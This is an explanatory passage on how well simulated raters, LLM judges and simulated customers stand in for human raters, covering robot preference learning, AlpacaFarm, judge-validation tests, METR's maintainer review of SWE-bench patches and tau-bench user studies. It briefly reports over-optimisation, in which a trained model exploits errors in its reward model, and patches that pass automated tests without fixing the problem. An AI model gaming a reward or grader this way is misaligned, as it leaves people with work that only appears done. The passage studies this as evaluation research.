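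In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which most people couldn't tell, and used 100 of the remaining pairs to update the reward model. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. The synthetic labels came from the oracle.

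The table gives each robot's performance as a share of what the same algorithm achieved when it trained directly on the task's reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Up to last feedback round: human | Up to last feedback round: synthetic | After last round: human | After last round: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

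Robots trained on human labels and those trained on oracle labels had nearly identical averages until the last round of feedback. The robots then kept training on their existing reward models, and the oracle-trained ones did better. The gap was largest for standing, where the human-trained robot hardly improved.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people were less able than the oracle to guide the robot once its behaviour came close to the target. If the experiment had stopped at step 190,000, the oracle would have seemed an excellent stand-in for people.

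The first round of feedback gives the cleanest comparison, because the robots had not yet diverged and both kinds of rater judged the same clips. After another 20,000 steps of training, the human-trained robots were ahead on all three tasks, by 0.66 to 0.54 for standing, 0.87 to 0.69 for walking and 1.01 to 0.96 for running. Most clips at this stage showed aimless movement, and people often called a tie. The oracle never did, because one clip's total was always at least slightly higher. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties explain the human advantage, which would fit the B-Pref result for the four-legged robot.

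Agreement between the crowd and the oracle poorly predicted how similar the trained robots would be. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's for 75 percent of pairs in walking, 71 percent in standing and 58 percent in running. Yet the robots' performance differed least in running and most in walking. If two raters disagree mainly about pairs in which neither clip is much better, this may do little harm in training.

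Agreement among people was no better a guide to how well their labels would work. Metcalf and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round, when human labels worked better than the oracle's, to 0.45 in the last round, after which human labels worked worse than the oracle's. When the researchers trained only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, instead of a random selection, performance fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, and rose only slightly for running.

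Random slips are an unlikely cause of the late gap, because they mostly cancel out in a majority of 50 votes. A majority vote doesn't help when the difference between two clips is too small for anyone to see, so Metcalf and colleagues' explanation remains possible. But the standing task had the largest late gap, even though people agreed strongly with each other on it in the later rounds. Across all of training, it was also the task on which people's labels matched the oracle's least often. This suggests that people shared a clear idea of good standing that differed from the reward function's.

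The experiment can't show which idea produced the better robot, because Metcalf and colleagues scored performance with the same reward function that the oracle used. A score of 0.61 means that the human-trained robot earned 61 percent of the reference robot's reward for standing, but nobody asked people whether it stood well. The walking task shows the problem. Human-trained robots scored 0.80 on it, yet the robot in the researchers' pictured example has both feet off the ground at once, which means it is running. The Atari and robotics experiments of 2017 and 2018 also scored performance with the oracle's reward function. In all these experiments, a rater who prefers behaviour other than what the reward function rewards counts as a worse teacher.

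After the first round, the human-trained and oracle-trained robots also produced different clips, so an early difference could affect every later round. Training offline, from a fixed set of recordings, avoids this problem. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a learner this way on scripted and on human preferences for seven sets of recordings. The average score was 78.6 with scripted preferences and 75.5 with human preferences. Most of the differences were small, and human preferences gave slightly higher scores on two of the seven sets. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was again on a simulated walking robot. Scripted preferences predicted the average result with human preferences well, but overestimated the result for that robot.

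### Why people do not simply add up reward

All the scripted teachers above compare clips by the reward earned within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this rule leaves out much of what people notice. In one of their examples, the first clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and the second shows a car in danger of crashing that escapes with a scrape. The first clip has no penalty yet and the second has a small one, so a teacher that adds up reward prefers the car that is about to crash.

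Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones. Let $V$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given situation. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip with total reward $R$ is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \bigl(R + V(\text{end})\bigr)$$

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and loses one point per step, so $V(\text{start}) = -5$. In one clip it drives two steps closer. It loses two points and has three steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip it drives two steps in the wrong direction. It again loses two points but is now seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The clips have the same total reward, but with regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, the first clip has a 98 percent chance of being preferred.

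Summed reward and regret also differ when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning scores well on summed reward, but poorly on the full version of regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either outcomes or decisions, and that training and the design of the rating screen influence which they use.

To test the idea, the researchers taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid of streets, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had passed a comprehension test. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, with a prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69, so both rules left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among pairs of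 clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

This may be one reason why the oracle did so well in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. They told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and, on the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Such instructions push people towards adding up reward. Raters who judge in their own way may differ more from the oracle.

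The choice of rule also affects what a system learns. If each of the van's steps earned a point instead of costing one, its best strategy would be to drive around forever. A teacher that adds up reward would still make the same choices between clips of equal length, because every total would rise by the same amount. A teacher that uses regret would change its choices, because driving towards the destination would now be a mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many projects train on real human preferences but interpret them as if people had added up reward.

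A scripted teacher can instead use a measure close to regret. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates artificial preferences between single actions by comparing how good each action is with the best one available. This makes the simulated rater more like the people in the delivery game, although the method still assumes a known reward function and perfect knowledge of the best strategy.

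### Language models and the value of noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to language models in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions paired with good answers. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Either crowdworkers or simulated annotators picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers used those choices to improve the model with several training methods.

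Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated annotators, each a different combination of prompt and OpenAI model. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older Davinci003. For training, the researchers also reversed a random 25 percent of the choices. Without these reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66 percent). The researchers had kept only the 16 of 34 candidate crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70 percent of the time.

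Dubois and colleagues then ran the whole process twice, once with simulated annotators supplying the training labels and judging the final models, and once with people doing both. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answer to one from Davinci003.

| Model | Simulated training and judging | Human training and judging |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning on a reward model) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
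| Best-of-1024 (a reward model picks from 1,024 answers) | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on answers picked this way) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no feedback | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model, no feedback | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on the preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

For the two models without feedback, only the judges differ between the columns. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.94. Dubois and colleagues report 0.98, but their figure includes four models they didn't train, ranging from the original LLaMA to GPT-4, and models that differ so widely in quality are easy to rank.

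The four methods that learned from feedback ranked in the same order with simulated feedback as with human feedback. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two random orderings of four methods would match one time in 24. Dubois and colleagues also left two methods out of the human evaluation because they had done badly during development, so it is unclear whether people would have rejected them too.

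The simulation matched human ratings less closely on rates and differences. Simulated judges put PPO below Davinci003, while people put it above. The simulation predicted that PPO would lead the starting model by 10.1 points, close to the 10.8 points found with people. But it rated Binary FeedME as equal to the starting model, and people rated it 6.4 points worse. A developer could have used the simulation to choose PPO, but not to predict whether people would prefer the resulting model to an existing product.

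When Dubois and colleagues trained models on human labels and pushed them harder towards a high reward-model score, people's approval rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward model. The 13 simulated annotators with reversed labels reproduced the rise and fall. Surprisingly, a single GPT-4 prompt did not, although it agreed with people more often than the noisy annotators did. When models were trained on GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept rising and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, whereas PPO was better with human labels.

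GPT-4's labels were too consistent to match human labelling. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of rater. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt, and 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators, rising to 0.43 when some of their labels were reversed. When the researchers tested the two sources of variation separately, the reversed labels accounted for most of the over-optimisation, and the 13 annotators without reversals didn't produce it.

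Random errors at equal rates don't change the ranking of finished models, but they do affect training. The reward model learns from a limited number of labels and picks up false patterns from some of the wrong ones. Best-of-1024 then picks the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers, and with more answers to choose from, the top score is more likely to result from one of those false patterns. A simulated rater without human noise therefore produces an unusually accurate reward model, so a developer who relies on that rater will overestimate how long training on human labels keeps helping.

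A less noisy rater can thus be a worse simulator of people, even when it agrees with them more often. But the right amount of noise is hard to know in advance. Dubois and colleagues chose 25 percent because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimisation, so their simulation matches human training on this point partly because they tuned it. They also found that the best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback, so a developer who picks a method in simulation still has to adjust it with human labels.

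The less noisy simulated rater, a single GPT-4 prompt, was the better choice for training a model that people will use directly. People preferred answers from a PPO model trained on its labels to Davinci003's answers 50 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels, 55 percent for PPO trained on human labels, and 44 percent for the starting model. PPO training on the noisy labels raised the win rate by ten points when the simulated judges compared the answers, but did not raise it when people did.

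## Simulated and human verdicts on the same outputs

Researchers can compare human and simulated raters more directly by leaving out the training and having both judge the same finished outputs, so that any difference between their verdicts comes from the raters. They can also reuse old human ratings to test another LLM judge, which avoids the expense of collecting new ones.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is a weak standard for showing that a judge performs as well as a person, although other researchers have since used it to argue that. In the earlier model of random slips, a judge can meet the standard and still make many errors of its own.

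### How pooled ratings flatter a judge

Many later studies also changed the comparison in a way that favours the judge. They combine several people's ratings of an output into one label, such as the majority verdict or the median score, and compare how well the judge matches that label with how well individual people match each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such study, by Zeng and colleagues, of commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. GPT-4's scores correlated with the average of six people's scores about as well as pairs of people's scores correlated with each other, and Zeng and colleagues took this as evidence of comparable performance.

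A pooled label is easier to match than one person's rating because pooling removes much of the noise. Suppose again that each person slips on 15 percent of items, so that two people agree 74.5 percent of the time. A judge that slips equally often will agree with the majority of five people 83 percent of the time. That is almost nine points above the rate at which two people agree, so the judge appears better than people, but it is no more accurate than any of them. A sixth person would also agree with the majority 83 percent of the time.

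He and colleagues correct for this by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person's label with the pooled label of the others. They reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability, using the best judge from each original study. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

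| What the raters judged | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages: reason for the change | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

When the comparison uses a held-out person, the judge does worse than people in every row, including readability and the reasons for changes, where it otherwise seems to do better. The gap is only 0.03 on the reasons and is not statistically significant on readability. This correction has less effect on the summaries because each had only three raters, so the pooled label for a held-out person combines just two people's ratings.

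LLM judges look strongest on outputs that people dispute. When all three raters gave a summary's content a different score, their agreement with each other was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. Holding out a rater does not remove this lead. The researchers selected these summaries because the raters disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among those raters but does not lower the agreement of a judge who took no part in the selection in the same way.

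To measure this effect, He and colleagues used two of the three human raters to determine which summaries counted as disputed and treated the third as the judge. The third rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same two raters by only 0.26 and 0.30, so its lead on disputed summaries is not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

More recent judges did not close the gap. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine ratings from several AI agents. Each of the five agreed with the pooled labels better than the original judge did in at most four of nine comparisons. Even on summaries whose content all three raters had scored identically, the new judges' agreement with the raters was only 0.52 to 0.68. The multi-agent methods did about as well as a held-out human rater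 on readability, but not on most other criteria.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each judge scored the summaries only once. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines how much an LLM judge's scores for the same output vary between runs.

To rank judges, He and colleagues propose a single score on which 0 means no closer to people's ratings than random scoring and 1 means as close as people are to each other. Outputs count for more when people agree on them. On a five-point scale, an output that three people score 5, 5 and 5 has a large weight, while scores of 1, 3 and 5 can reduce its weight to zero. On the reasons for code changes, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and the three newer models between 0.75 and 0.80. But outputs on which people disagree still count towards the acceptance rate, so a judge could score well and still get that rate wrong.

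### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A held-out person is a fair benchmark for a judge, but that doesn't settle how close the judge has to come to it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge is close enough. The procedure needs at least three human raters and usually between 50 and 100 rated outputs.

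The researcher leaves out one rater and looks at each output that this person judged. If the model's verdict matches more of the remaining raters than the left-out person's verdict does, the model is closer on that output. A tie counts in favour of both. Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be the share of outputs on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model wins against that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

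$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time is the most expensive. The researcher repeats the comparison for every rater and corrects for running several significance tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

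Suppose that on 100 outputs the model is closer to the other raters 12 times, the left-out person is closer 18 times, and they tie 70 times. Then $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is 0.82 and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.68, and its margin of 0.14 is large enough to win. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.78, and its margin of 0.04 is too small to be significant. A model can therefore win even when the person is closer to the other raters more often. Passing the test means that the model is good enough given how much cheaper it is, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person.

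Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict in 68 percent of comparisons there, while pairs of experts agreed 66 percent of the time, so it would have counted as human-level by the older standard. The failure may partly reflect a shortage of data, since the dataset had only 120 comparisons with about two experts each.

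A judge's success also depended on which quality it was rating. For images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test for colour-related features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. For chatbot replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed the test for sensitivity but failed it for four of the ten qualities. A developer who wants a judge to rate several qualities has to test it on each one.

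Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge can predict the acceptance rate. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as "accept" or "reject", the best possible judge always gives the raters' majority verdict, which can badly misstate the acceptance rate, as in the earlier example of the chatty service agent. They suggest a modified test for tasks where minority opinions matter.

Another way to test a model is to replace one human rater with it and see whether the raters still agree as much. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) did this with 3,500 written explanations, each rated by five people. When one of the larger models replaced a random rater, agreement usually stayed the same or rose. Yet the best model, GPT-4o, had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the majority rating. Agreement can stay high despite this difference because one unusual rater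 has little effect when the other four are human.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could make up for a shortage of human raters. The majority verdict of three people correlated at 0.89 with that of all five, compared with 0.83 for two people and a model. They advise against replacing people completely.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of swap into a statistical test in *ALTRA-TEST*. Their main aim was to avoid having to follow individual raters across many outputs, as the Alternative Annotator Test requires. Crowdworkers may rate only a few outputs each, and many datasets don't record who gave which rating. Of the 20 datasets used in the paper, 11 did not meet the requirements of the existing tests.

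Their procedure needs only several human ratings per output, whoever gave them. It draws a random sample of outputs, allowing repeats, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates the agreement among these ratings, $R_{\text{human}}$, then replaces one rating per output with the model's and calculates the agreement again, $R_{\text{mixed}}$. After 300 such draws, the model passes if the following quantity is above zero in at least about 95 percent of them:

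$$R_{\text{mixed}} - R_{\text{human}} + 0.1\,(1 - R_{\text{human}})$$

The last term is the allowance, which lets disagreement grow by up to 10 percent. The mixed panel's agreement may fall by up to 0.04 if human agreement is 0.60, but by only 0.01 if human agreement is 0.90. The test is therefore stricter on tasks where people agree closely.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95, or 47 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

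Results depended heavily on the task. All the models tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Human agreement on that dataset was 0.90, and replacing one human rating with a model's reduced it to 0.61 at best. A current model's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it can replace human raters on another.

One image-labelling dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether inaccurate models could pass the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

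The test becomes uninformative when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one near-random rating with another changes almost nothing. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below that, with agreement as low as 0.01 for synthetic speech and 0.04 for video. This seriously limits the test, because developers often want a simulated rater for these preferences.

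A model can also pass the test by matching only the larger of two groups of raters. If researchers know which group each rater belongs to, they can run the test separately for each group.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All these comparisons treat each rater as having one verdict on an output, but a person may consider more than one reasonable. For example, a remark may be toxic if meant seriously but harmless as a joke between friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most studies force raters to choose one answer, so the results don't show whether they would also have accepted another.

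This can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose a company wants to block any reply from its service agent that could reasonably come across as rude. Of 100 replies, people find 60 clearly polite, 10 clearly rude, and 30 that could be either. When forced to choose, they rate those 30 polite. Judge A also rates the 30 polite, and gives only that verdict even when allowed to give more than one. Judge B rates them rude when forced to choose, but marks both verdicts as reasonable when allowed to give more than one.

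On forced choices, simulated rater A agrees with people on all 100 replies and simulated rater B on only 70, so the developer picks A. But A would block only 10 of the 40 replies the company wants to block, whereas B would block all 40. More forced-choice ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake because, as Guerdan and colleagues prove, the same forced choices are compatible with infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit.

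One study measured how much the method of choosing an LLM judge could harm the judge's performance on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. Researchers asked each LLM judge for a single verdict and, separately, for every reasonable verdict, repeating each question ten times. They then compared choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices against a method that took account of all reasonable verdicts. They assessed performance by how well the judge filtered outputs and estimated the share with a given property.

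In one toxicity example with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small made the best filtering decisions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's. In their final study of nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by forced choices could give results up to 31 percent worse than using their own method.

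Selecting judges by forced-choice measures also led to worse estimates of approval rates. A fluency judge selected by one such measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best judge did. This happened even under the assumption that people saw only one reasonable verdict on each summary, because the judges themselves often accepted more than one.

These losses depend on how often someone who gave a negative verdict would also have accepted a positive one. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this rate because the datasets contained only forced choices, so they tried a range of rates based on the judges' own behaviour. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as their method until the assumed rate reached about 20 to 30 percent. The 31 percent loss is therefore a plausible worst case, and asking people for all the verdicts they consider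 reasonable could show how common such losses are.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. If forced-choice ratings already exist, it also helps to collect ratings with and without the "maybe" option for a small sample of outputs. In the experiments, 100 outputs rated both ways were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete information.

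### Automated tests and project maintainers

An automated grader can also differ from people for the simpler reason that it checks only part of what they care about. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Its grader passes or fails each patch an AI agent writes by running a set of tests on it. In the study of hypothetical merge decisions described earlier, METR measured how often project maintainers would accept the same patches.

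Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also told them not to reject a patch for failing to add new tests, which made it easier for the AI patches to be accepted.

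METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 of the problems. The grader had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from patches that passed the grader but that maintainers rejected.

Maintainers' decisions are noisy too, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent. METR used this figure as the human ceiling and divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

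Before the adjustment, the grader's pass rate averaged 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. The adjusted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance in the AI results can't explain it. Together, the two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58 percent of the AI patches and maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

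The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR's calculation treats the 68 percent as exact. With 47 patches, a 95 percent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 55 to 81 percent. Using the ends of that interval would give gaps of about 16 and 30 points, respectively.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted acceptance rate is too high and the true gap is larger. Some rejections of human patches may also have been correct, because a project may have become stricter after merging them. On average, maintainers judged the human patches to be 90 percent of the way to a patch they would merge.

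For each rejected patch, maintainers could give one of three main reasons: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models. Maintainers thus rejected passing patches partly for poor code quality, but also for functional errors that the tests should have caught.

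METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the best models available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. For scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. The overall gap was more robust and appeared in all three projects.

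METR used one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and suggests that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. It does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents. Maintainers may also change their standards as they review more AI-written code. The study's firmest result is that benchmark scores do not measure how often maintainers would accept the patches, though METR still considers the scores useful for comparing models.

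Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. This limits any comparison of finished outputs. Suppose maintainers accept 40 percent of the first patches from each of two agents. After one round of comments, they accept another 40 percent of one agent's patches but only another 5 percent of the other's, because it misunderstood most of the comments. The two agents would score the same in a study of first patches, although maintainers would end up accepting 80 percent of one agent's work and 45 percent of the other's.

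In a conversation, the user also influences the output being judged. An LLM judge and a customer may agree perfectly when they rate a finished transcript, but the transcript contains the agent's replies to only one user. Another customer might have given less information or lost patience, and the agent might then have failed. Only a study in which people use the agent themselves can show how often that happens.

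## User studies that replace simulated users with people

To test whether simulated customers lead to the same results as real ones, researchers need to change the customer and nothing else. They can do this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline, and each task gives the customer written instructions that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

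The agent has the company's rules and tools, which are commands for looking up and changing records. A language model normally plays the customer. After the conversation, a program passes the agent only if the database exactly matches the one correct final state and the agent's messages contain any information the customer was supposed to get. If the task calls for a backlit keyboard and the agent sends one without a backlight, it fails, even if the customer agreed to the exchange. The same program can check conversations with real people, so apart from chance, any difference in pass rates comes from how the customers behave.

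### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues, whose air-purifier customer appeared earlier, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent passed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with a simulator.

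The agent's pass rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models that developers had trained to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role's instructions, not to greater realism.

The simulators were easier for agents to deal with than people were, in several ways. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49 percent of the time, and people's 15 percent. When an agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, one participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one. Simulators also tended to supply details before the agent asked for them.

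These habits probably explain much of the higher pass rate, but the study did not test them one at a time. A simulator can also get the pass rate right without behaving like a person. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, ratings and pass rates into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3. Yet when the researchers compared pass rates on tasks of similar difficulty, Claude's average error was 8 percentage points, no larger than the error between groups of people.

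The 14-point gap between people and the most generous simulator also depends on which people the researchers counted. They used GPT-5 to select only conversations in which the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a sample of 51 conversations, one researcher considered 40 acceptable, and GPT-5 rejected 6 of those. Screening removes careless participants, but it may also remove some who were confused, as real customers often are. If the agent did worse with them, the true gap is larger. Role-playing may have the opposite effect, because participants paid to pretend probably don't try as hard as customers who want their own money back.

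After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 steps more human-like than people did on a three-step scale, and its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 steps too high on a five-step scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were 0.15 steps too low, also on a five-step scale. A company relying on these ratings would overestimate how many customers would come back and slightly underestimate how many thought their problem was solved.

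Part of the difference may be because participants could see the agent's intermediate steps, such as searches, on screen. Some complained that these steps made its replies wordy. GPT-5.1 rated a transcript of the conversation rather than taking part in it.

τ-bench's own pass-or-fail check matched people's verdicts even less well. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the failed tasks successful, and 33 percent of the passed tasks unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures imply that participants considered roughly two-thirds of all the conversations successful, about the same share as the check passed. But the participants and the check agreed on only about half of the individual conversations, which is no better than chance.

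When a customer disagrees with the check, the customer may be the one who is mistaken, because customers can't see the database and may leave satisfied with a botched refund. The check can also be too strict, because it allows only one correct final state, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. Refusals add to the disagreement, because an agent that politely refuses a request forbidden by company policy should pass, but the customer may still report that the task failed. The 70.6 percent therefore shows how poorly the check predicts acceptance at the end of a conversation, but not how many of those customers would still be satisfied after checking their accounts.

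Zhou and colleagues tested whether instructions could make a simulator behave more like a person. On 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11 percent. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent, and the model showed less emotion than before. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error in pass rates rose from 18 to 29 points. This was a small test of one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

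### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated pass rates erred in both directions, so a developer can't correct for easy simulated customers by subtracting a fixed number of points. They first ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never passed to tasks it had passed every time. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted these 18 tasks with the same agent.

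Across the 18 tasks, the agent's pass rate was 50 percent with the simulator, by design, and 45.2 percent with participants from the United States. The errors were much larger at particular levels of simulated pass rate. The agent passed 30.8 percent of the time with people on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks it had passed 60 percent of the time with the simulator. The average error across the six levels was 15.1 points.

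Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that passes a task 20 percent of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the lowest level were probably not as hard as they looked. Five more simulated runs might have produced some passes. The selection method can't easily explain the overestimate at the 60 percent level, but three tasks are too few to show that simulators' overestimates always occur on moderately difficult tasks.

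Pass rates also depended on which model played the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, with the same agent, the pass rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake the nine-point difference between the two Claude models for an improvement in its agent. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the benchmark during training.

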